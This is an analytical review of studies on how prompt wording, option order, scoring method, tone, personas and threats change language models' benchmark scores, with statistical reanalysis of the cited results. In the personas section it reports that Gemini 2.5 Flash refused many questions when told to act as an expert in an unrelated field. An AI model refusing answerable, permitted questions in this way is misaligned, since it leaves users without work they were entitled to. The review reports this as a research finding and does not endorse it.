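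The typical MMLU spread of 4.5 points over 24 prompts implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points per model. If two models' scores vary independently across templates, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If their true gap is 1 point, as between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, the weaker model scores higher under about 27 percent of templates. On MMLU-Pro, where the gap is 9 points and the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.7, this practically never happens. But a change of template could easily reverse the order of Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, which are half a point apart on MMLU-Pro (56.2% and 55.7%).

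Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, measured such reversals by changing the order of the answer options. Shuffling can spoil a question with an option such as "All of the above", so they hand-edited the questions in three MMLU subjects (college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts) until every order made sense. They then tested 11 open models on the 300 questions without examples, using both the original and shuffled option orders. Yi-6B fell from 41.3% to 33.0% and from third place to ninth. Llama-2-13B-chat rose from 31.7% to 37.6%.

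They summarised the change with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. Alzahrani and colleagues report 0.564, and their accuracies show that this is τ itself. Of the 55 pairs of models, 12 changed order and 43, nearly four in five, did not (counting one that ended level), and (43 − 12)/55 is 0.564. They describe their figures as (τ + 1)/2, but on that scale 0.5 means no relation, so 0.564 would mean the shuffled ranking was almost worthless.

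Chance alone would have reversed the order of some pairs of models. A score near 37% on 300 questions has a margin of error of 5.5 points either way, and the models in third to eighth place started within 6.3 points of each other. The two best models and the worst one kept their ranks.

A related test on all of MMLU changed the ranking much less. This time, Alzahrani and colleagues moved each option together with its letter, so that a list might begin with C. All 11 models lost between 1.3 and 9.7 points. But by the accuracies the paper lists, only 3 of the 55 pairs of models changed order, and the models in each of those pairs had started within 1.4 points of each other. The two tests shuffled the options differently, but the number of questions probably explains much of the difference in results.

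Option order can distort scores when the correct answers are unevenly distributed. When Alzahrani and colleagues moved every correct answer to position A, Llama-2-7B's MMLU score rose from 41.8% to 66.4%, because the model chose A very often. With every correct answer at D, it scored 23.4%. The score of Yi-34B, the strongest model in the test, still varied between 66.2% and 78.1%. An ordinary exam spreads its correct answers over the letters, so the points a model gains by favoring A roughly offset the points it loses. Llama-2-7B's average over the four positions is 39.1%, close to its normal score.

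Small wording changes had almost no effect. Removing the subject's name from the heading, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", moved no model's zero-shot score by more than 1.4 points, and τ stayed above 0.9. Two kinds of "minor" change can therefore have very different effects, so an average over a mixed set of templates depends on how many of each kind the set includes.

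### Prompts that never ask for a letter

One objection to much of the evidence for prompt sensitivity is that many of the prompts never tell the model what form the answer should take. A person given a question followed by "I think it is" might reasonably reply with a sentence. If the marking program expects a letter, the score would then reflect a misunderstanding about the format.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues tested ten minimal and ten explicit prompts on each dataset in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (February 2026). Some of the minimal prompts for MMLU only add a phrase such as "Everything points to" after the question and its options, and one adds nothing. A typical explicit prompt is "Pick the best option and reply with only the corresponding letter", with the permitted letters in brackets. They used five models of 3 to 13 billion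 parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, on three datasets of texts to label and four of exam questions (MMLU, the two parts of ARC, and CommonsenseQA).

On the exam questions, the spread averaged 20 to 30 points with minimal prompts and 2 to 3 points with explicit ones. Pecher and colleagues don't define "spread" and report standard deviations elsewhere, but here they probably mean the range between the best and worst scores. A standard deviation of 30 points would require the best and worst of ten scores to be nearly 60 points apart on average. Explicit prompts raised mean accuracy by only about 3 points, so most of the minimal prompts probably worked nearly as well and a few failed badly.

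The failures coincided with very low probabilities for the answer labels, between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹ under minimal prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompts that gave the labels more probability tended to score higher (correlation 0.757), which supports Guo and colleagues' check on the total probability of the permitted answers.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction. All ten explicit prompts for MMLU end with the cue "Answer:", but only two of the minimal ones do. Three of the other minimal prompts end with the question and its options, and five end with the start of a sentence for the model to complete. A minimal prompt with a proper cue, like MMLU's original prompt, might score much better than these. The explicit prompts also resemble each other more than the minimal ones do, because they all paraphrase one request, so their scores would be similar even if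 instructions had no special value.

Pecher and colleagues found that adding two solved examples per answer label raised accuracy and reduced the variation between prompts more consistently than any other remedy they tried, especially in instruction-tuned models. An example that ends in a letter shows the model that it should answer with a letter, as an instruction would. This may explain why scores tend to look more variable between prompts in zero-shot tests than in five-shot tests.

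Prompts with explicit instructions sometimes lowered the scores of the smaller and older models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-13B, on the text-labelling tasks. They lowered every model's score on sorting news articles by topic. Most of these drops were in base models.

### Marking what the model wrote

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attributed differences in scores between templates to the way answers are marked. They gave seven instruction-tuned models the same questions under 12 templates paraphrased by GPT-4o, and marked the results in two ways. One was likelihood scoring over the answer options, which was possible only for the four open models. In the other, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each written reply with the correct answer and decided whether they matched. Their exams did not include MMLU, but three of them were multiple choice.

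The contrast between the two scoring methods was greatest for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under judge scoring, it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that standard deviation cannot be more than about 2.4 points apart. Because 25% is chance level, the wide spread under likelihood scoring mostly reflects a failure of the scoring method.

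The judge also made the ranking of the open models steadier. The numbers below are average rank correlations between pairs of templates, where 1 means that two templates put the four models in the same order:

| Exam | Likelihood scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation, but the GPQA Diamond results in the last row are a reason for caution. That exam has only 198 questions, and even with a judge, the order of four models of similar size changed a good deal from one template to another. The paper's headline figure of 0.90 for this exam comes from adding three commercial models, which are easier to tell apart from the open ones.

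The human check in the same study is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each exam under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same verdict under every template, compared with 52% on GPQA Diamond. On the other 48% of GPQA Diamond questions, the model answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Because people marked these answers, a faulty extraction rule did not cause the differences.

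A judge's results can also depend on how its instructions are worded. Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare open-ended replies from four models under 100 variations of the judge's instructions, and the models' ranking changed under 36% of them. Checking a reply against a known answer is much easier than judging quality, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same ARC-Challenge scores from two different judges. They also found that a good rule can be as stable as a judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the average rank correlation was 0.96 both for a judge and for a program that recognises equivalent expressions. For a multiple-choice exam, a carefully tested rule for extracting the letter should work just as well as a judge and cost less.

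### What survives explicit instructions

The remaining spread in these tests is a few points. Pecher and colleagues found 2 to 3 points over ten explicit prompts. On ARC-Challenge, the judged scores of Hua's four open models have standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.1 points, which over 12 templates implies spreads of roughly 1.5 to 3.5 points. The typical spread of 2 points on MMLU-Pro is similar, and the 4 to 5 points on MMLU are somewhat higher. So the objection seems right about the spreads of 20 points and more on ordinary exams, which come mainly from prompts or scoring paths that leave the answer format unspecified. But it doesn't explain the remaining few points, which are enough to reorder models that are close together.

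These figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, most of them small, so they don't show whether the remaining spread has shrunk in later models.

Prompts also appear to change more than the form of the reply. Pecher and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from the model's internal activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. On the exam questions, the classifier was about 10 points less accurate when the model had received a minimal prompt. If the prompt affected only how the model expressed an answer it had already found, the activations should have been about equally informative with either prompt.

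Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked at the internal effect of templates that mean the same thing. They compared 12 templates on 500 questions each from MMLU and three other exams, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. If π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities of the correct answer under two templates, then approximately

|log π₁ − log π₀| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

where Δh is the difference between the model's internal representations of the two prompts, and g measures how steeply the log probability changes with the representation. If the model treated the two prompts as the same, Δh would shrink towards zero from layer to layer. In Llama-3.2-3B it grew, from near 0 to about 70. This leaves room for the probabilities to differ but does not force them to, because the right-hand side is only an upper limit. Liu and Chu also found that the template generally had more influence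 than the question on the raw scores that the model assigns to tokens. That sounds alarming, but a template that raises the scores of all four letters equally does not change the answer.

### The best template differs from question to question

Polo and colleagues' results suggest that the best template for one model is unlikely to be the best for another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a University of Potsdam master's thesis that appeared online in October 2026, indicates that the best template changes even between questions put to the same model. It studied four models from two families and found that a single template was rarely the best or the worst across all examples.

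The thesis separates a template's general quality from its interaction with a particular question. Suppose template P gets the first of two questions right and the second wrong, and template Q does the reverse. Both score 50%, so the spread between their scores is zero, although every answer changed. In Sadrieh's experiments, the interaction between the wording and the specific example accounted for 54% of the variability per example on average. It exceeded 70% on two language tasks, one of which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

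This fits the small spreads across all of MMLU and the large ones within its subjects, since gains on some questions cancel losses on others when there are enough questions. It also fits the GPQA results, where individual answers changed but the average barely moved. It limits what a search for a better template can achieve, because the template that scores highest on 100 practice questions may just suit those questions. This was probably true of the best of the 30 medical prompts that Liévin and colleagues tried.

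Sadrieh tried to remove the instability during training. A common method is to train a model on several phrasings of each instruction, but different phrasings can push the same parameter in opposite directions. This happened with at least two phrasings for 57% of the trainable parameters, and averaging the changes cancelled about a fifth of their total. Two methods for resolving these conflicts before the update nearly halved the variance per example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Other training methods raised accuracy but did not reliably make the answers more consistent.

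## Politeness, formatting and personas on graduate science questions

Sadrieh found that the best wording differs from question to question, but asking each question only once per wording can't show whether a difference comes from the wording or from chance. To address this, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School repeated each question many times under each prompt in four Prompting Science Reports, published between March and December 2025.

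### GPQA Diamond and the design of the reports

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, although they spent over half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the right field got 65%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The Wharton reports give 65% as the experts' score on Diamond, but that must be the score on the full set, because the checkers got every Diamond question right.

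GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the exam came out. On September 1, 2026, the best score on *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, was 95.45%, and the company no longer runs new models on the exam. The Wharton results come from older models that were unsure of many questions, so a prompt can change more of their answers.

| Report | Models | Prompts | Questions | Runs of each question |
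|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness and format, March | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 198 GPQA Diamond | 100 |
| Threats and tips, August | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 198 GPQA Diamond, 100 MMLU-Pro | 25 |
| Personas, December | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 198 GPQA Diamond, 300 MMLU-Pro | 25 |

The remaining report, from June, is about asking models to think step by step. The March experiment ran at temperature 0, and the August and December experiments ran at temperature 1, where replies vary more.

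### "Please", "I order you" and the format line

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, started from the standard GPQA prompt, which ends by telling the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is", followed by its choice. Their unformatted prompt dropped this line. A polite prompt opened with "Please answer the following question", and a commanding one with "I order you to answer the following question". With 100 replies to each question, they needed a rule for when a model had passed it. They used three pass marks: right in every run, in at least 90 runs, or in at least 51. These are the shares of the 198 questions passed, to the nearest point:

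| Model and prompt | Every run | 90 runs | 51 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with format line | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4o, without format line | 22% | 30% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, "Please" | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, "I order you" | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with format line | 30% | 33% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini, without format line | 17% | 23% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini, "Please" | 15% | 24% | 43% |
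| GPT-4o-mini, "I order you" | 16% | 23% | 37% |

Removing the format line lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 12.1 points at the strictest mark, which requires all 100 replies to a question to be correct. It made no significant difference at the majority mark, so the line made the models more consistent without making them right more often. One likely reason is that the line makes a model commit to an option within a few words, and at temperature 0 it will usually commit to the same one. Without the line, the model may write an explanation first, and small numerical differences between runs can make long replies diverge. A few unreadable replies would produce the same pattern, because a single one fails a question at the strictest mark.

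The polite and commanding prompts scored much like the unformatted one at the strict marks, which suggests that they also lacked the format line. The team's descriptions don't settle this, because the report presents the two prompts as changes to the opening words only, while the online summary, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, prints the format line under all four prompts, including the unformatted one. The fairest comparison is therefore between "Please" and "I order you". At the majority mark, GPT-4o scored 4.0 points higher with the command (p = 0.065), and GPT-4o-mini scored 6.6 points higher with the polite request (p = 0.006). Because two models from the same family moved in opposite directions, these results give little support to any general rule about politeness.

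### Large swings on single questions

Accuracy on single questions varied much more than these totals. GPT-4o got question 158 right 61 percentage points more often with "Please", and question 105 right 63 points more often with "I order you". Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction. The ten that favour "Please" add up to 3.2 questions and the ten that favour "I order you" add up to 4.0, so together they change the score on the 198-question exam by 0.4 points.

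This invented example has six questions. Each cell is the share of 100 runs the model answered correctly, and the middle column shows results for the same polite prompt on another day.

| Question | "Please" | "Please", repeated | "I order you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 88% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 95% |
| 4 | 85% | 86% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 6 | 95% | 94% | 95% |
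| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The two polite columns differ only because of run-to-run randomness, by a few points per question, and this gap shrinks as the number of runs grows. The difference between the wordings would not shrink. After a thousand runs, the model would still get question 1 right about 90% of the time under the polite prompt and 30% under the command. The averages agree only because the command gains a total of 95 points on questions 2, 3 and 5 and loses 95 on questions 1 and 4. With one run per question, each cell would record only right or wrong, so the experiment could not distinguish question 1, where the wording matters, from question 5, where the model is right about half the time.

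The real swings are too large to be this kind of luck. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly under both prompts, the difference between two sets of 100 runs has a standard deviation of 7 points, and the largest of 198 such differences would be about 20 points. However, repeated runs at temperature 0 may not be independent, because runs sent together can share the same small numerical quirks. Sending the same prompt in two separate batches, as in the invented table, would measure this.

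Nobody knows how to predict which wording will help which question, so a user with one question has no reason to prefer either prompt, even though one may be much better for that question.

### What the pass mark changes

GPT-4o scored 47% under the majority threshold and 30% under the strictest, based on the same replies. Its lead over GPT-4o-mini also shrank from 6.6 points to half a point, and neither lead was statistically significant.

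A strict mark depends heavily on the number of runs. If a model gets a question right with probability p in each independent run, the chance that it is right in all n runs is

pⁿ

If a model has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly in each run, its chance of being right in every run is 37% with 100 runs and 78% with 25. "Right in every run" was therefore a much harder standard in the March report, which used 100 runs, than in the later reports, which used 25.

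Meincke and colleagues compare all three thresholds with 25%, the score expected from random guessing, and conclude that neither model significantly beat guessing at the strictest one. The 25% baseline suits a guesser who picks one option and repeats it, as a model at temperature 0 might, but a guesser who chose afresh each time would almost never be right even 51 times in 100. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the chance of ten right guesses in a row on five-option questions at one in ten million. The right baseline for GPT-4o lies somewhere between zero and 25%, so its score of 30% is probably better evidence of knowledge than the report implies.

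Looser rules, by contrast, can pass questions that a model mostly gets wrong. If a question passes when any of 100 replies is right, a model that guessed at random each time would pass virtually every question. A rule that takes the most common answer can pass a four-option question with only 26 right replies out of 100.

A model can also be consistently wrong. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls a model sure of a question if it gives the same answer in at least nine of ten runs, whether or not that answer is correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of its GPQA questions for every person who ran the test. Part of this confidence came from the position of the options, because the model chose D too rarely whatever D contained.

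*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a newer test from Google DeepMind, takes the strict approach further by requiring success on several versions of each task. It has 136 families of four related prompts that people find easy, most with images. Not all the items are multiple-choice. Some ask for a count or a list of colours, and the judge model that marks the replies has rules for lettered options, numbers, durations and rubrics. The four versions may also have different answers, so they differ in more than tone. A model passes a family only if it answers each version correctly in four runs, 16 in all. The team estimated the chance of this from six runs per prompt.

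| Model | Right on a single try | Right in all 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra had a random 2.2% chance of error in every run, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors are concentrated in a few prompts that it nearly always fails. Across the 18 models in the main comparison, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost score to prompts that a model missed in all six runs and half to prompts that it missed in only some. For the best twelve models, most families with a failure had only one failing version. But several models often failed the same version, so some versions are probably harder than others. Such a difference in difficulty is less likely between "Please" and "I order you".

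### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, June 2025) found that asking models without built-in reasoning to think step by step generally improved their average accuracy slightly. It also made their answers more variable, so they sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right. A higher average can therefore come with a lower score at the strictest mark. Reasoning models gained little or nothing from the request and took considerably longer. Preet and colleagues similarly found that step-by-step prompts helped only models not set to reason.

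The team also noticed that many recent models reason in writing without being asked, so asking them to is redundant. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, testing 29 open models on mathematics and logic problems, nearly all with free-form answers. On school mathematics, the models wrote more than 16 tokens about a third of the time even when the prompt forbade any working. A prompt that asks for a direct answer is therefore a poor baseline, because the model may already be reasoning.

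Ariel and colleagues therefore built a stricter baseline by writing the start of the model's answer and stopping the model after 16 more tokens. On a set of competition mathematics problems, step-by-step prompting raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over the ordinary direct prompt and by 16.0 points over the strict baseline. Only the 16.0-point gain compares reasoning with no reasoning.

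The effect of solved examples also reversed with the choice of baseline. On school mathematics, five examples that gave only the answers lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when models could write freely, but raised it by 2.9 points when they had to answer immediately. The examples cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. Such examples can thus teach a model the answer format while discouraging it from reasoning. This lends some support to the same guess about o1-preview on MedQA, although that model's reasoning is built in and may respond differently.

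### Threats, tips and personas

The August 2025 report *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues) compared a plain prompt with eight additions. These included offers of a thousand or a trillion dollars, threats to punch the model or kick a puppy, a plea that the question mattered for the user's career, a story about paying for a mother's cancer treatment, and an email warning that the model would be shut down if it missed any of 100 trials.

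In the December report, *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) told models to be a world-class expert in one of eight fields, or to be a layperson, a young child or a toddler. The table sorts the instructions from all four reports by their usual effect on average accuracy, using the majority mark for the March report.

| Usual effect | Instruction | Details and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
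| Raised it | "Think step by step", in models without built-in reasoning | Small gain, less consistent answers |
| Lowered it | Layperson, child or toddler persona | All three lowered o4-mini's GPQA score, but the child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 9.8 points |
| Lowered it | Shutdown email, in Gemini models | Sharp drops for both Gemini models on MMLU-Pro |
| No reliable change | "Please" or "I order you" | Opposite directions in two models |
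| No reliable change | Removing the format line | Lowered scores at the strict marks |
| No reliable change | Other threats, pleas and tips | The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's MMLU-Pro score by nearly 10 points |
| No reliable change | Expert persona | The engineering expert raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's MMLU-Pro score by 8.9 points |
| No reliable change | "Think step by step", in reasoning models | Much longer replies |

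Testing eight prompt additions on five models gives 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each exam, so about two would look significant by chance at the 5 percent threshold. Meincke and colleagues found five significant differences on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, nearly all in the Gemini models. Some of these effects are therefore real, but they are specific to particular models. When the prompt included the email, the Gemini models replied to it instead of answering the question.

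The August report also describes swings of up to 36 points on single questions, but these are weaker evidence than the swings in the March experiment. With 25 runs per prompt, the difference between two prompts on a question the model gets right half the time has a standard deviation of 14 points, so chance alone could easily produce a swing of 30 points or more on at least one of the 198 questions.

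Matching the persona to the subject didn't help either. A physics expert persona did no better on physics questions than the plain prompt, and a mismatched expert persona could lower scores. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to act as an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in 10.56 of 25 runs on average, usually saying it lacked the expertise. If refusals count as wrong, the model could score at most 58% under that prompt.

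Personas may still be useful for other kinds of question, though *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found only small changes in the ratings of open-ended answers. A general expert persona raised the average from 4.376 to 4.387 on requests for advice and lowered it from 4.435 to 4.330 on requests to explain a concept.

### A contrary result on rudeness

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o's accuracy rose steadily as prompts became ruder, from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The differences were significant in paired tests over ten runs.

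*Mind Your Tone* used 50 questions, so its 4-point difference is two questions. ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answer key. The paired tests compared the averages of repeated runs, so they show that the difference would probably recur on these 50 questions, not that it would appear on another 50. The Wharton politeness experiment had four times as many questions, ten times as many runs and two models instead of one. Its GPT-4o result leans the same way as the result in *Mind Your Tone*, but its GPT-4o-mini result goes the other way. The Wharton commands are milder than the insults in *Mind Your Tone*, so the two experiments do not test quite the same thing.

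Later studies used more questions or more models:

| Study | Models | Questions | Runs | Gap between best and worst tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobariya and Kumar, 2025 | 1 | 50 | 10 | 4.0 points |
| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | 1,446 | 10 | At most 1.9 points between any two tones, by broad field |
| Dobariya and Kumar, 2026 | 4 | 570 | 10 | 1.3 to 12.5 points |
| Kumar and Dobariya, 2026 | 4 | 570 | 10 | 0.8 to 3.0 points |

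*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence on tone for models of GPT-4o's generation, because it used the most questions. It tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on six MMLU subjects. The models usually scored slightly lower with very rude prompts than with neutral or polite ones, but only 4 of the 54 comparisons within individual subjects were significant, and 2.7 would be expected by chance.

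Dobariya and Kumar (2026) revisited their result in a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*. On the same 50 questions, GPT-4o now scored between 80.4% and 82.6%, and its score did not rise steadily as the prompts became ruder. On 570 MMLU questions, tone changed the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 2 points or less, but it affected two smaller models much more. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score from 82.4% to 71.2%, and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by 10.4 points. A question-by-question test of the Flash Lite result gave a p-value far below 0.001, so that drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

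These large effects nearly vanished two months later, when Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, gave the same four models tone prefixes of similar length and told them to reason step by step before answering. GPT-5-nano now scored 86.9% with the threatening prompt and 86.4% with the neutral one. Both the prefixes and the request for reasoning had changed, so either could be responsible, but reasoning is the more likely cause and may also explain the small spreads on MMLU-Pro.

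Tone still affected the length of the replies, by up to 44% in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Some of that effect has little to do with politeness, because the rude prefix also told the model not to "give any extra text". GPT-4o's replies averaged 223 tokens after the rude prefix and 291 after flattery. A cleaner test of rudeness would use insults without instructions about how to answer.

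## Reasoning models on the LSAT and ten other question sets

Tone made almost no difference in Kumar and Dobariya's experiment once the models reasoned before answering. If reasoning was the cause, models that reason by default should score about the same under almost any wording. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, April 2026) tested this on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students. Its logical reasoning questions present a short argument and ask, for example, which assumption the argument needs. Its reading comprehension questions follow a passage, and both types have five options.

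### Three prompts for eight models

Ku's three prompts differed in how much they told the model to do:

- The minimal prompt was "Here is an LSAT Logical Reasoning question. What is the answer?", or the same for reading comprehension.
- The expert prompt told the model that it was an instructor with a perfect score of 180. It also prescribed a method in five steps, such as eliminating each wrong option for a specific reason.
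- The letter-only prompt told the model to reply with the letter of the answer and nothing else.

The letter-only prompt restricts only the visible reply. All eight models still write a chain of thought first, so this prompt does not test how well they answer without reasoning.

Ku used 77 questions from the April 2025 test, which came out after every model's training cutoff, and 1,037 questions from ten older tests, which the models may have seen. Two of the models are small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and their developers trained them to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Accuracies are in percent:

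| Model | New: minimal | New: expert | New: letter only | Older: minimal | Older: expert | Older: letter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100.0 | 98.7 | 96.1 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
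| QwQ-32B | 92.2 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 55.8 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.2 | 59.7 | 70.1 | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |

One question is worth 1.3 points on the new test, and each large model's score there differs between prompts by at most three questions. The perfect score in the paper's title came from Kimi K2 Thinking with the minimal prompt. It missed one question with the expert prompt and three with the letter-only prompt. A model that gets 97.2% of questions right, as Kimi did on the older tests, has about an 11% chance of getting all 77 questions on the new test right. With six large models and three prompts each, at least one perfect score was likely.

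### Cochran's Q

McNemar's test compares two prompts on the same questions, and Cochran's Q extends it to three or more. Suppose that there are k prompts. Let G be the number of right answers under one prompt, T the total over all prompts, and L the number of prompts under which the model got a particular question right. Then

Q = (k − 1)(kΣG² − T²) / (kT − ΣL²)

The numerator grows as the prompts' totals differ more. Questions that the model gets right under every prompt or wrong under every prompt add nothing to the denominator. With three prompts, the denominator is twice the number of questions with mixed results.

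Claude Opus 4 got 76, 74 and 74 of the new questions right with the three prompts, 224 in all. The sum of the squares is 16,728, so the numerator of Q is 2 × (3 × 16,728 − 224²), or 16. Ku reports a Q of 2.67, so the denominator is 6, which means three questions had mixed results. If the prompts were equally good, Q would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability of a value at least this large would be e^(−Q/2), or 0.264. This is no evidence of a difference between the prompts, though the approximation is rough with only three mixed questions.

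Only one of the eight models showed a significant difference between prompts on the new test. The 8-billion-parameter model got 41 questions right with the minimal prompt and 54 with the letter-only prompt (p = 0.010). If the prompts had no effect, at least one of eight results would be this extreme about 8 percent of the time. On the older tests, this model's three scores were within 1.5 points of each other (p = 0.617), so the apparent benefit of the letter-only prompt was probably due to chance.

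No model's overall score differed significantly between prompts on the older tests. Two large models did worse on the logical reasoning questions with the expert prompt than with the minimal one. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16 of 633 instead of 6 (p = 0.009), and Kimi K2 Thinking missed 26 instead of 14 (p = 0.046), although Ku calls Gemini the only exception. Both models did slightly better on reading comprehension with the expert prompt. Eight models and two question types make 16 tests, so about one false positive would be expected by chance. Even so, prescribing a method may lower the score of a model that already has its own.

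### Equivalence within 2 points

A small or noisy experiment can produce a high p-value in Cochran's test even when the prompts differ in quality, so Ku also ran equivalence tests. The procedure, called TOST ("two one-sided tests"), starts from the assumption that two prompts differ by at least 2 points, and the data must rule out a difference that large in either direction. Two prompts pass at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −2 and +2 points.

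On n shared questions, let b be the number that the model gets right only under one prompt and c the number that it gets right only under the other. The difference is (b − c)/n, and the interval is approximately

(b − c)/n ± 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

GPT-5 missed 12 of the older questions with the minimal prompt, 14 with the expert prompt and 15 with the letter-only prompt. Its Q of 0.93 implies that it got only 15 questions right with some prompts and wrong with others. The minimal and letter-only prompts differ by 0.3 points, and with so few mixed results, the interval for that difference runs from about −0.3 to 0.9 at its widest, well inside the margin.

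The 7-billion-parameter model answered about 400 of the 1,037 questions correctly with some prompts and incorrectly with others. On average, two prompts gave different results on about 265 questions, so the confidence interval for the difference between their scores would extend about 2.6 points either way even if the scores were identical. The small models had almost no chance of passing a 2-point equivalence test on this exam, because passing would have taken at least 1,700 questions. Their results are compatible with both no effect and an effect of several points.

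Ku compared three pairs of prompts for each model, on all the older questions and on each question type, making nine comparisons per model. GPT-5 passed all nine and the small models passed none. The counts for the other models are inconsistent. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed eight in the main results but five in the detailed breakdown. There, the first five models in the table passed all three comparisons on the full set of older questions, and QwQ-32B passed two.

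### What a 2-point margin hides near the ceiling

Two points on 1,037 questions is about 21 questions, but GPT-5 missed only 12 with the minimal prompt. A new prompt that fixed all 12 errors and introduced none would raise the score by 1.2 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.7, and the two prompts would still count as equivalent under the test. A prompt that caused 14 new errors and fixed none would also count as equivalent, although it would more than double the number of mistakes.

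Ku's results show that the wording of the prompt made little difference to the large models' scores in points, but it could still have changed their number of errors by a large proportion. A quarter of GPT-5's errors is about 0.3 points, and showing that the scores differ by less than that would take roughly 3,000 questions, even if the model scored the same with every prompt.

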